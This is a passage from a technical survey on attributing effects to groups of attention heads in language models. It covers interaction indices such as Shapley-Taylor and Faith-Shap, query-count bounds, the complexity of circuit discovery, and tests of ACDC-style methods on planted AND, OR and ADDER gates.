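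P and B receive some credit, unlike in single ablation, because in some orders one of them returns while the other is still missing. But the values don't reveal that the two are redundant. Three heads that contributed 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 independently would have the same Shapley values. This is because the Shapley value divides every interaction equally among its members:

φ(i) = Σ m(T)/|T|, summed over all sets T that contain i,

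where m(T) is the Möbius coefficient. H gets half of {H, P}, half of {H, B} and a third of the triple's −1, which makes 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, list the four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies:

- Efficiency: the values sum to the score of the intact model minus the score with everything ablated.
- Symmetry: heads that play identical roles receive equal values.
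- Linearity: if two scores are added, the values add too.
- Dummy: a head that never changes the score receives zero.

With few players, the exact calculation is quick. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses it to split one head's effect among its query, key and value inputs. Each input can be clean or corrupted, so there are only eight combinations. If the query and key matter only together, each receives half of their joint effect.

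### Shapley-Taylor

An interaction index of order k gives a score to every set of up to k heads. For k of 2 or more, many indices satisfy the four axioms, so a unique index needs a further requirement. Dhamdhere and colleagues add the interaction distribution axiom, under which an interaction among the heads in T adds nothing to any smaller set with fewer than k members. Effects above order k therefore all go to sets of exactly k heads. The resulting Shapley-Taylor index is

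- m(S), if S has fewer than k members
- Σ m(T)/C(|T|, k), summed over all sets T that contain S, if S has exactly k members.

The proof of uniqueness uses the fact that any value function is a weighted sum of AND functions, each of which equals 1 when every head in some set T is intact and 0 otherwise. The weights are the Möbius coefficients. By linearity, we only need to score a single AND function. Under the dummy axiom, every set with a member outside T scores zero. If T has more than k members, the interaction distribution axiom also gives zero to its subsets with fewer than k members, which leaves only those of size k. Their scores are equal by symmetry and sum to 1 by efficiency, so each is 1/C(|T|, k). If T has k members or fewer, T itself scores 1 and every other set scores zero.

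For H-P-B at order 2, the single heads score zero, since restoring one head to an otherwise ablated model has no effect. The triple's −1 splits equally among its three pairs, so {H, P} and {H, B} each get 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and {P, B} gets −1/3. The negative score indicates that P and B are redundant. The scores sum to 1, as efficiency requires.

The "Taylor" in Shapley-Taylor refers to the Taylor series. Suppose each head is intact independently with probability x, and consider the average score as x rises from 0 to 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that at order 2, each head's single score is the derivative of this average with respect to that head's probability at x = 0, and each pair's score is the mixed second derivative with respect to the two heads' probabilities, averaged over x with weight 2(1 − x). For P and B, the mixed derivative is −x because they are redundant only when H is intact,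 so their pair score is −1/3.

An older measure, the Shapley interaction index, weights all values of x equally but does not satisfy efficiency. If the score contains a single three-way interaction of size c, the index gives each of the three pairs c/2, for a total of 1.5c. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair c/3.

### Faith-Shap

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from a different property of the Shapley value, which is that it provides the best linear fit to the value function under a particular weighting. They extend the fit from single heads to sets of up to ℓ heads, choosing scores E(T) that minimise

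Σ μ(S) [v(S) − Σ E(T)]².

The outer sum runs over all sets S of intact heads, and the inner sum over the subsets T of S with at most ℓ members. Their theorem states that only one index of this form satisfies all four axioms. With n heads, its weights are

μ(S) ∝ (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)],

and the fit must be exact for the empty and complete models. Symmetry makes the weights depend only on the size of S, efficiency forces the two exact fits, and the dummy axiom settles the rest.

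Tsai and colleagues also solve the minimisation in closed form. For a set S of s heads,

E(S) = m(S) + (−1)^(ℓ−s) · s/(ℓ+s) · C(ℓ, s) · Σ [C(t−1, ℓ) / C(t+ℓ−1, ℓ+s)] m(T),

summed over sets T that contain S and have t > ℓ members. At order 2 this simplifies. An interaction among t heads adds 6/(t(t + 1)) of its coefficient to each pair it contains and −2(t − 2)/(t(t + 1)) to each single head.

In the H-P-B example, the triple's −1 therefore adds −1/2 to each pair and +1/6 to each head. {H, P} and {H, B} score 1/2, {P, B} scores −1/2, and each head scores 1/6. These scores again sum to 1. The fit misses the score of each of the six partly ablated models by 1/6. If the Shapley-Taylor scores are used as a fit, they are exact for models with one intact head but off by 1/3 for models with two, so their total squared error is twice as large.

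The two indices differ only in how they treat interactions above the chosen order. If there are none, both equal the Möbius coefficients and, as *TT-FSI* (2026) notes for Faith-Shap, the fit reproduces the value function exactly.

When there are such interactions, the two measures can differ greatly. Tsai and colleagues imagine 11 people on a task that needs at least two. Each person contributes 1, and every pair loses 0.2 through friction, so the whole team produces 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0. Shapley-Taylor gives zero to every person, because one person working alone produces nothing, and zero to every pair, because the team's total of zero is all that remains to divide among them. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to construct the example.

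Faith-Shap can also give odd scores. Suppose ten heads are fully redundant, so that only ablating all ten does any damage. At order 2, Faith-Shap gives each pair a score of 0.055 of the damage and each single head −0.145, although ablating a head never reduces the damage. The scores are regression coefficients that make sense only together. They also change with the maximum order. In H-P-B, raising it from 2 to 3 changes the score of {P, B} from −1/2 to 0. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) describes this dependence as a disadvantage because it complicates comparisons between orders.

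### Counting from the intact model

Measuring the damage from the intact model changes the Möbius coefficients, and the two indices respond differently.

| Set | Shapley-Taylor, score | Shapley-Taylor, damage | Faith-Shap, score | Faith-Shap, damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {H} | 0 | 1 | 1/6 | 7/6 |
| {P} and {B}, each | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| {H, P} and {H, B}, each | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| {P, B} | −1/3 | 2/3 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
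| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Switching the starting point between all heads intact and all heads removed changes only the sign of Faith-Shap's pair scores, whereas Shapley-Taylor makes {P, B} the weakest pair from one end and the strongest from the other. This is because the two indices emphasise different states of the other heads. Shapley-Taylor's weight of 2(1 − x) is greatest near the starting point. In a large model, Faith-Shap's weight is close to 6x(1 − x), which is the same from either end and greatest when half of the heads are intact. An experimenter looking for redundancy in a working model should therefore apply Shapley-Taylor to the damage caused by removing heads, so that the states near the intact model get the most weight.

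### Estimating an index from samples

Computing exact values requires the scores of all 2ᴺ sets of intact heads. The output is also large, since order 2 on 1,024 heads has 524,801 coefficients, including the constant. Dhamdhere and colleagues avoid this by first choosing a few influential input features and computing the index only among those. Heads could be chosen by their Shapley values, which would keep P and B, but not by single ablation.

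The other option is to estimate the index from a sample of queries. A simple method restores heads in random orders, as in the definition of the Shapley value, but each pair then needs its own set of queries. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) rewrites the index as a weighted sum of v(T) over all sets T, where the weight depends only on the size of T and how many members of the pair it contains. Every query then updates the estimate for every pair. The estimates are unbiased, and after K random queries the probability of an error above ε is at most σ²/(Kε²), where σ² is the variance of one weighted query.

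That variance grows with the size of the model. Thies and colleagues' bound on the variance of ProxySHAP's correction also applies here, and they give matching lower bounds. If the score lies between 0 and 1, estimating a pair's Shapley interaction index with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 100,000 queries for 1,024 heads, ignoring the constant in the bound.

Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *SVARM-IQ*, reduce the variance by sorting the queries into groups for each pair, according to how many other heads are intact and which members of the pair are. They average each group separately. For the Shapley interaction index of a pair, they prove

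mean squared error ≤ (2/B) × the sum of the group variances,

where B is the number of queries left after some preliminary ones. For an image with 16 patches, 5,000 of the 65,536 possible queries were enough to produce estimates barely distinguishable from the exact values. But the proof assumes at least one preliminary query for each group of each pair. With 1,024 heads there are about 4,084 groups per pair, so this step alone would take 2.1 billion queries. The algorithm can run without it, but the theorem would no longer apply.

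Because Faith-Shap is a regression, an experimenter can also estimate it by fitting the polynomial to a random sample of queries. This regression estimate was more accurate than SHAP-IQ on a language model with 14 input words and more accurate than SVARM-IQ on an image classifier with 14 regions. SHAP-IQ did better on a synthetic function with 30 inputs, and the regression has weaker theoretical guarantees. With 1,024 heads, the standard way to solve the regression would need a matrix of 524,800 by 524,800 numbers, or about 2.2 terabytes. KernelSHAP-IQ estimates the Shapley interaction index by regression, fitting single effects first and then fitting pairs to what remains. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that it converges for pairs and conjecture the same for larger sets.

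| Estimator | Index | Guarantee | Largest tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-IQ | all three, but only the top order of Faith-Shap | unbiased, error bound | 14 inputs, 30 synthetic |
| SVARM-IQ | all three | unbiased, error bound | 16 inputs |
| KernelSHAP-IQ | Shapley interaction index | convergence proved for pairs | 16 inputs, 40 synthetic |
| ProxySHAP | up to ten indices | exact once every set has been queried, if corrected | thousands of inputs |

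ProxySHAP reaches larger sizes because it computes the index from its fitted decision trees. A pair can have a non-zero score only if both heads appear on the same path from a tree's root to one of its leaves, so most pairs need no calculation. Fitting the trees finds the interactions, and the index only summarises them. The other three estimators estimate a score for each set in a given list, usually all pairs, without searching for interactions first.

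This difference between summarising and finding matters more for larger groups. If three heads are fully redundant, Shapley-Taylor at order 2 gives each of the three pairs 1/3 of the damage. Three separate redundant pairs, each responsible for a third of the damage, would receive the same scores. Telling the two cases apart requires either order 3, which adds 178 million coefficients, or a search that identifies the triple first.

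### Converting a sparse Fourier fit

A sparse Fourier fit from SPEX or ProxySPEX can supply that search. Butler and colleagues list closed-form conversions from Fourier coefficients to all the indices described here, so the conversion needs no further queries. For the Shapley value it is

φ(i) = −2 Σ F(S)/|S|, summed over sets S that contain i and have an odd number of members.

In H-P-B, the coefficients −3/8 for {H} and 1/8 for the triple give H a value of −2 × (−3/8 + 1/24) = 2/3, as before. The coefficients of pairs do not affect the result. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses this fact to estimate only the odd part of the value function, and it uses ProxySPEX to choose which terms to include.

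To compute Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, the experimenter converts the Fourier coefficients to Möbius coefficients and applies the formulas above. In an order-2 score for a pair, the pair's own Fourier coefficient is multiplied by 4. The coefficient of a triple that contains the pair is multiplied by 4/3 in Shapley-Taylor and by 0 in Faith-Shap. For {P, B}, where the pair's coefficient is −1/8 and the triple's is 1/8, Shapley-Taylor gives −1/2 + 1/6 = −1/3 and Faith-Shap gives −1/2. All odd-order coefficients cancel out of Faith-Shap's pair scores, so only the sign of these scores changes when the experimenter counts from the other end.

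An error in one Fourier coefficient changes a pair's score by at most four times that error, so the conversion is fairly stable. The greater risk is that the queries used for the fit ablate about half of the heads. Shapley-Taylor's single scores describe a model with only one head intact, or only one ablated if the experimenter measures damage, so the fit has to extrapolate in either case.

### What an average hides

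Suppose heads P and B are fully redundant when at least 90% of the other 1,022 heads are intact, and have no effect otherwise because the model is already too damaged. This is plausible for a language model, and it is the kind of redundancy that matters in normal use. The indices give this redundancy very different values.

| Index | Size of the score for {P, B} |
|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor, from the empty model | 0.01 |
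| Faith-Shap, from either end | 0.03 |
| Shapley interaction index, from either end | 0.10 |
| Shapley-Taylor, damage from the intact model | 0.19 |
| Average over random half-ablations | effectively 0 |

A complete redundancy can therefore receive a score of 0.01, which an experimenter would probably dismiss as noise. The score may also be near zero if two heads reinforce each other in some states of the model and replace each other in others, because these opposite effects can cancel in the average.

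*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza et al., 2026) proposes recording the extremes instead. A pair's synergy is its largest positive interaction over all states of the other components, and its redundancy is the size of its most negative one. In H-P-B, {P, B} has a redundancy of 1 and a synergy of 0, while {H, P} has a redundancy of 0 and a synergy of 1. The paper's profile for individual components works less well here. This profile defines a head's redundancy as its effect when restored alone minus its smallest effect in any state. P has no effect alone because H is missing, so its redundancy is zero and its profile is identical to H's.

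To show that single numbers are inadequate, Aghilar and colleagues use a model that predicts whether the sum of three random bits is odd. Knowing one or two of the bits doesn't help, and knowing all three reduces the squared error by 1/2. They state that Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give every pair zero, but this holds only at order 3. At order 2, the formulas above give each pair 1/6 for Shapley-Taylor and 1/4 for Faith-Shap. These nonzero values still support their broader argument, because they indicate pair effects where only a three-way effect exists.

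Extremes are harder to estimate than averages. A sample of queries may miss the only state in which a pair interacts, and when scores are noisy, the largest of many measurements tends to be too large. Aghilar and colleagues avoid the first problem in GPT-2 by restricting the analysis to ten heads and testing all 1,024 subsets.

Other work on attention heads makes limited use of these indices. In their pruning experiment on Llama, Butler and colleagues choose heads directly from the Fourier fit, without converting it to an index. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy in Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2026) ranks heads for pruning in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama by an approximate Shapley value, but computes the ranking without ablating any heads. Its value function is the joint entropy of the heads' attention patterns on 500 maths problems, so a pair's interaction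 reflects how much their patterns overlap, and two heads can attend to the same tokens yet affect the output differently. The approximation also drops every interaction above order 2. In H-P-B, that would give H a value of 1 and P and B 1/2 each, which add up to twice the total to be shared.

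## Query counts and guarantees compared for a model with 1,024 heads

For a model with 1,024 heads, the methods described so far take from 20 to more than 500,000 queries. These counts are hard to compare directly because the methods return different kinds of results and rely on different assumptions. The figures in the table are for queries that average the score over 100 prompts, with one forward pass per prompt.

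| Method | Returns | Queries × passes per query | Assumes | Guarantee | If the assumptions fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | damage from each head alone | 1,024 × 100 = 102,400 | additivity, if used to predict joint damage | exact for single heads | misses redundant heads |
| Attribution patching | estimate of the same damage | no queries; 200 forward and 100 backward passes | score nearly linear in each head's change | error bound only if the curvature is known | also misses heads with saturated attention or cancelling effects |
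| All pairs | joint damage of every pair | 523,776 × 100 = 52.4 million | no larger groups | exact for pairs | misses larger groups |
| Adaptive search for hidden groups | one complete group | 20 × 100 = 2,000 for a pair | monotone damage, correct yes/no answers, critical heads kept intact | finds a group with certainty | may report irrelevant heads |
| Lasso on single effects | one weight per head | 100 to 400 × 100 = 10,000 to 40,000 | sparsity and additivity | bounded error for suitable designs | treats interactions as noise |
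| Sparse Fourier recovery | list of interactions | SPEX: 43,008 × 100 = 4.3 million; ProxySPEX: up to 81,920 × 100 = 8.2 million | few large interactions; for ProxySPEX, also a hierarchy | none | predicts new ablations poorly |
| Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, by sampling | scores for heads and pairs | about 100,000 × 100 = 10 million | bounded scores | depends on the estimator; the best are unbiased | estimates too noisy to use |

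The last row gives the figure for the closely related Shapley interaction index, with a standard error of 0.1. Converting an existing Fourier fit instead takes no further queries.

The adaptive search's query count looks low partly because its row leaves out the search for critical heads. Testing every head alone first brings the total to 1,044 queries, or 104,400 passes, 98% of which come from that first step.

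The ProxySPEX figure is the largest budget that Butler and colleagues used, 8n log₂ n queries for n components. This formula assumes that the number of important interactions grows in proportion to n. For the 96 heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B, it gives about 5,000 queries. Testing all 4,560 pairs of those heads would take fewer, so ProxySPEX is worth running there only to find interactions among three or more heads, or to measure effects averaged over many states of the model. Above about 110 heads, the formula gives fewer queries than there are pairs, and at 1,024 heads it gives less than a sixth as many.

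### How many prompts per query

Measuring a logit difference takes one forward pass per prompt, but generating a written answer takes one per token. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* scores each ablated model on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with written solutions. If each solution runs to 100 tokens, one query takes 10,000 passes and a Lasso with 300 queries takes three million, although most of these passes take little compute because they process only one new token.

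Averaging over 100 prompts suits an adaptive search, in which a single wrong answer misdirects everything after it. It is a poor choice for a regression on random ablations. Suppose the experimenter can afford T passes and uses m fresh prompts per query, which allows T/m queries. The variance of an estimated Fourier coefficient is then roughly

(m × variance across ablated sets + variance across prompts) / T,

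and this is smallest at m = 1. With 10,000 passes and standard deviations of 0.25 across sets and 0.4 across prompts, 100 prompts per query give a standard error of 0.025, while one prompt per query gives 0.005. The totals in the table therefore overstate what the regression methods need, by up to a factor of 100 if the prompts vary little.

### One harmful set among 2¹⁰²⁴

Every saving in the table depends on some structure in the value function. Suppose a behaviour fails for exactly one set of ablated heads and survives every other ablation. A query on any other set then rules out only that set. If all 2ᴺ sets are equally likely to be the harmful one, the probability of finding it within q queries is at most q/2ᴺ. Adaptive and randomised searches do no better, because every query returns the same answer until the search succeeds. Even with 20 heads, there are about a million sets to try.

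Monotonicity rules out this example, because ablating any larger set that contains the harmful one would also have to do damage. But monotonicity is not enough by itself. Suppose that ablating 513 or more heads always breaks the model, and ablating 512 or fewer never does, except for one particular set of 512. This behaviour is monotone, but only queries on sets of exactly 512 heads help to find the exception, and each negative result rules out only the set tested. The experimenter has to try these sets one by one, and the number of them has 307 digits.

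A more realistic problem is finding a small hidden group in a model that tolerates only limited ablation. Every query returns a negative answer until one contains the whole group, so a search that is guaranteed to succeed must include every possible group in at least one query. The number of queries needed is therefore at least the number of possible groups divided by the number that fit in one query.

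| Heads in the group | Prefix search, no limit on ablation | At most 100 heads ablated at once | At most 10 heads ablated at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | at least 106 | at least 11,640 |
| 3 | 30 | at least 1,104 | at least 1.5 million |
| 4 | 40 | at least 11,616 | at least 217 million |

The number of heads that can be ablated without breaking the model may therefore matter more than the choice of algorithm. If a model still works with 100 heads ablated, finding interacting triples takes about as many queries as one sweep of activation patching.

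### Reading the weights does not remove the difficulty

The counting arguments apply to an experimenter who sees only scores. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can work out the harmful sets of every network from its weights. The paper studies multi-layer perceptrons and treats each neuron as a component.

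In the circuit ablation problem defined by Adolfi and colleagues, the task is to find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output, given a network, a prompt and the number u. They prove that this problem and a corresponding one for activation patching are NP-complete. An answer to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but a fast way to find answers would also solve tens of thousands of other problems with no known fast method. They also rule out efficient algorithms that only approximate the smallest set, under several definitions of approximation.

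Trying every group of k neurons among N takes on the order of Nᵏ tests. For groups of four among 1,024 components, that means 45.5 billion tests, whereas a method that took 2ᵏ × N steps would need about 16,000. A method like this is called fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that its running time may grow very quickly with k but grows only polynomially with N. Adolfi and colleagues prove that circuit ablation is W[1]-hard, which is strong evidence that it has no such method, even for networks with few layers and small weights. The prefix search can still find one group quickly because it assumes that damage is monotone.

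One of their two more tractable problems is to determine whether a behaviour survives removing any subset of some chosen neurons, up to a given size. This tests directly for redundancy, and its difficulty depends mainly on how many neurons the experimenter chooses. Ten candidate attention heads have 1,024 subsets, so checking them all takes as many queries as ablating each of the model's 1,024 heads individually. Twenty candidates take over a million queries.

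The other requires a quasi-minimal circuit, meaning a set of components that sustains the behaviour and includes at least one known component whose removal breaks it. Binary search finds one in about ten queries for 1,024 heads. Suppose P is again head 300 and B head 700, and H is head 900. Ablating the first 699 heads leaves the behaviour intact, and ablating the 700th as well destroys it. The circuit therefore consists of heads 700 to 1,024, and B is the component known to break it when removed. The prefix search starts with the same ten queries, then looks for B's partner. The quasi-minimal circuit by itself includes 323 idle heads and doesn't show that P could replace B.

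Adolfi and colleagues suggest that practical circuit-discovery algorithms such as ACDC, which removes one component at a time, mostly solve this easier problem. That would explain why the circuits these algorithms find often contain unnecessary parts. The hardness results describe the worst network of each size, so trained networks might be easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it.

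### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The NP-completeness results imply difficulty only if P ≠ NP. Here P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, not the head called P. Whether P ≠ NP was still an open question in December 2026, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two complexity theorists. The W[1]-hardness results need the further assumption that W[1]-hard problems have no fixed-parameter tractable method.

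Researchers used to derive that second assumption from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula made of three-part clauses, takes time exponential in the number of variables. The best deterministic algorithm that *An Isomorphism between Subexponential and Parameterized Complexity Theory* cites takes about 1.473ⁿ steps for n variables. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation.

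If ETH were true, finding k mutually connected points in a network of n points would take time of about n to a power proportional to k, so exhaustive search would be close to optimal. Now that ETH has been refuted, any similar claim that relied on it to show that testing all groups of k components is nearly optimal has lost its support. But Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true. Adolfi and colleagues state their results in terms of NP-hardness and W-hardness, which the refutation does not overturn.

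The claimed refutation also doesn't give experimenters a usable algorithm. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The lower bounds on query counts are unaffected because they come from counting possible sets and don't depend on the speed of computation. Even a proof that P = NP wouldn't change them for an experimenter who sees only scores.

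### Circuits with proofs

Researchers normally check a circuit on a sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead proves that the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's output for every input in a continuous region. The method joins the full network to a copy reduced to the circuit, feeds both the same input, and uses a verification program to prove the bound, which requires heavy computation. A similar construction covers every replacement value that the ablated components could take over such a region.

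On image classifiers trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset, only 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling agreed with the model throughout the region. All of the proved circuits did, and they were only slightly larger, but each took about 50 minutes to find, compared with under a second for sampling. The proof method depends on verification programs that cannot yet handle large language models.

Their analysis of minimality applies to any test of whether a circuit works, including an ordinary score with a threshold.

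| Kind of circuit | What it requires | Tests for 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | at least one known component is indispensable | about 10 |
| Locally minimal | removing any one component breaks it | up to about 525,000 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any set of components breaks it | 1,024 if the test is monotone |
| Cardinally minimal | no smaller circuit works | exponentially many in the worst case |

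A locally minimal circuit can fail to be subset-minimal because some of its components cancel. In one of Hadad and colleagues' examples, three components output x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the network combines them with exclusive-or. The two copies of x₁ cancel, leaving x₂. Removing only one copy therefore breaks the circuit, but removing both does not.

If the test is monotone, a single pass that tries to remove each component in turn ends at a subset-minimal circuit. In the H-P-B example, a pass that reaches P before B removes P but keeps B and H. It keeps B because P is already gone, even though ablating B alone in the full model has no effect. This shows that B has at least one partner among the removed heads, and the prefix search can find one in at most ten more queries. Reporting only the final circuit omits this information.

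Hadad and colleagues also prove a duality between circuits and blocking sets, which are sets whose removal leaves no working circuit. When the test is monotone, a smallest set that includes a member of every blocking set is a smallest circuit. The minimal blocking sets are the jointly necessary groups, counting a critical head as a group of one. In H-P-B these groups are {H} and {P, B}, so the smallest circuits are {H, P} and {H, B}, each with one member from each group. A complete list of jointly necessary groups would therefore yield a smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues build the list by testing every set of one, two or three components. This is feasible for their small networks but would take about 179 million tests for 1,024 heads.

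They also show how to make a test monotone. A circuit passes only if it works for every permitted replacement of the other components, including their original values and any mixture of original and replacement values. Adding a component to a passing circuit fixes that component at its original value, which the test already covered, so the larger circuit must pass too. This solves the problem of heads that cancel each other's damage, but to declare a set of heads harmless, the experimenter must show that ablating any subset of them is harmless. For 20 heads, that again means about a million combinations, unless a verification program can check them all together.

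A different guarantee comes from Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, who address the sensitivity of circuits to the choice of prompts. They delete each prompt at random with probability p, run an existing discovery algorithm on what remains, and repeat this many times. If a component appears in more than a fraction τ of the resulting circuits, they certify it as included. If it is absent from more than τ, they certify it as excluded, and otherwise they make no decision. With high confidence, a certified decision stays the same after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions in the set of prompts, where r is

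log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, this gives r = 5, but each run uses only about a tenth of the prompts. The method works on models as large as GPT-2 small. However, it certifies only that the algorithm's answer is stable, and a stable answer can be wrong. An algorithm that relies on single ablations will exclude both P and B from every sample, and the procedure will certify both exclusions.

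### A staged search and the backup it drops

Gradients give information about single heads with by far the least compute. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, attribution patching on 100 prompt pairs takes as much compute as 400 forward passes, or four queries. But it requires a score with a usable gradient, which accuracy lacks, and enough memory for the backward pass. Set queries require only forward passes and the ability to overwrite the heads' outputs, and they measure joint effects directly.

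One compromise is to shortlist heads by gradient, as Kramár and colleagues do, and then run set queries on the shortlist. With a shortlist of 50 heads, testing every pair takes 1,225 queries instead of the 523,776 needed for all 1,024 heads, and finding a single hidden pair takes at most 12.

In the H-P-B example, however, the gradient at the intact model is 1 for H and 0 for both P and B, the same as for the 1,021 idle heads. If ties are broken at random, a shortlist of 50 includes both P and B about 0.2% of the time. If P and B are only partly redundant, ablating P alone might lower the score by 0.3, with B compensating for the rest. P then makes the shortlist, but B still does nothing in the intact model and has less than a 5% chance of being included. If B is left out, the set queries that follow never ablate it, and the experimenter concludes that P is a minor head without a partner.

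Kramár and colleagues propose checking for missed components by patching random subsets of everything outside the shortlist. If P and B are both outside it, a random half contains both about a quarter of the time, so ten queries expose the pair with 94% probability, provided the model still works without half its heads. But if P is on the shortlist, it stays intact throughout the check, and ablating B has no effect. The check therefore misses a dormant backup whose primary is visible.

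Recomputing the gradient after ablating P would reveal B, because B matters by itself once P is gone. The experimenter can reuse the activations from the corrupted prompts, so each recomputation takes the equivalent of 300 forward passes, and a shortlist of 50 heads takes 15,000. Doing this for all 1,024 heads would take about 307,000, 170 times fewer than patching every pair, and could find P and B even if both score zero at first. The estimates would still have the usual errors of attribution patching, so the experimenter would need to verify the strongest pairs directly. This search would still miss a fully redundant group of three, because after one head is ablated, each of the other two can still compensate for the loss of the other.

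## Tests on networks whose interactions are known in advance

If a search of a language model finds no redundant heads, either the model has none or the search missed them. Nobody has a complete list of the jointly necessary groups in a large language model, so researchers usually can't tell which. They therefore also test their methods on small networks and formulas in which they planted the interactions themselves.

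### One branch kept, one discarded

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the 2023 paper that introduced ACDC, includes an early test of this kind. ACDC works backwards from a model's output, trying to remove each component's incoming edges one at a time. To test an edge, it replaces the value the edge carries with the value from a corrupted prompt. If this raises the KL divergence from the full model's output by less than a threshold, ACDC deletes the edge and tests the remaining edges without it.

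The planted network is a one-layer transformer with two heads, each of which writes 1 to a one-dimensional residual stream. An MLP turns their sum x into 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is 1 if at least one head is intact and 0 if both are ablated, so the heads are fully redundant. ACDC deletes the first edge it tests, because the other head keeps the output at 1. Deleting the second edge would then lower the output to 0, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit contains one head, and the order of testing determines which.

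Two other methods did no better. HISP, which ranks components by a gradient score, found neither head. Subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the components by balancing accuracy against size, found one head along with several parts that play no role in the gate.

According to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery*, many easy fixes exist, but it is less clear which would help with real language models. One planted gate is enough to prove that ACDC can drop one member of a redundant pair, but it gives no evidence of how many such pairs a trained model contains.

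The same researchers also tested for the opposite error, finding circuits that don't exist. They scrambled a trained model's weights, which destroyed the behaviour, then used each method to look for a circuit that reproduced the original model's output. All three methods did worse than on the trained model, as they should. But HISP and subnetwork probing still had some success when the ablations used zeros, which suggests that they are somewhat more prone to this error.

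### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, extend the planted OR gate to a family of three. A gate consists of a receiver component and the senders that feed into it. Chen and colleagues define the types by what happens to the receiver's effect on the output when senders are ablated:

- AND: the receiver has an effect only if every sender is intact.
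- OR: the receiver keeps its effect as long as at least one sender is intact.
- ADDER: every intact sender adds to the receiver's effect, which is largest when all are intact and zero when none are.

Heimersheim and Nanda had observed that noising reveals AND gates but not OR gates because it starts with every sender intact, while denoising reveals OR gates but not AND gates because it starts with every sender ablated. Both reveal ADDER gates. Chen and colleagues add an analysis of how this asymmetry affects different search algorithms, which they check on three versions of the one-layer transformer.

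| Gate | MLP output for a sum of x | Both heads intact | One ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x), with one head writing 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

ACDC, edge attribution patching (EAP) and Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over edges, all found both heads of the ADDER gate in either direction.

| Method | AND, noising | OR, noising | AND, denoising | OR, denoising |
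|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | both heads | one | one | both |
| EAP | both | neither | neither | both |
| Edge Pruning | both | one | one | both |

EAP misses the OR gate under noising because the curve is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is zero. Edge Pruning drops one branch because keeping both would make the circuit larger without improving its output. The mask's initial values determine which one it keeps.

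Integrated gradients would change the result for EAP. As x falls from 2 to 0, the slope of the OR curve is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second half, while the slope of the AND curve is 1 and then 0. Each head would therefore score 0.5 in both gates. The method would find all the heads, but it couldn't distinguish redundant heads from heads that work only in combination.

Whether dropping a branch is a mistake depends on the purpose of the circuit. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge of each OR gate, so ACDC's answer is correct if the purpose is to reproduce the behaviour. They call a circuit complete if removing it from the model does as much damage as possible. The smallest complete circuit contains every edge of the OR and ADDER gates but only one edge of each AND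 gate, so ACDC's answer is incomplete.

### Combining noising and denoising

To recover all three types of gate, Chen and colleagues run both kinds of patching. In ACDC, they add the increase in KL divergence from noising an edge to the increase from denoising it, and keep the edge if the sum exceeds the threshold. The denoising term keeps both branches of an OR gate, and the noising term keeps both branches of an AND gate. In EAP, they add the two gradient estimates. In Edge Pruning, they train two masks and average them, because the two goals interfere when a single mask is trained on both.

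The combined method measures two effects per edge instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation. Chen and colleagues argue that this adds little time because the two runs can happen in parallel, but they give no timings.

They also use the two directions to label edges. An edge that appears only in the noising circuit is assigned to an AND gate, one that appears only in the denoising circuit to an OR gate, and one that appears in both to an ADDER gate. According to the table above, this works for EAP but not for ACDC or Edge Pruning. These two methods keep one branch of an OR gate under noising and both under denoising, so one branch appears in both circuits and is wrongly labeled ADDER. One branch of each AND gate is mislabeled in the same way. Recording the two effects separately during a combined ACDC run should avoid this, since that run keeps every branch.

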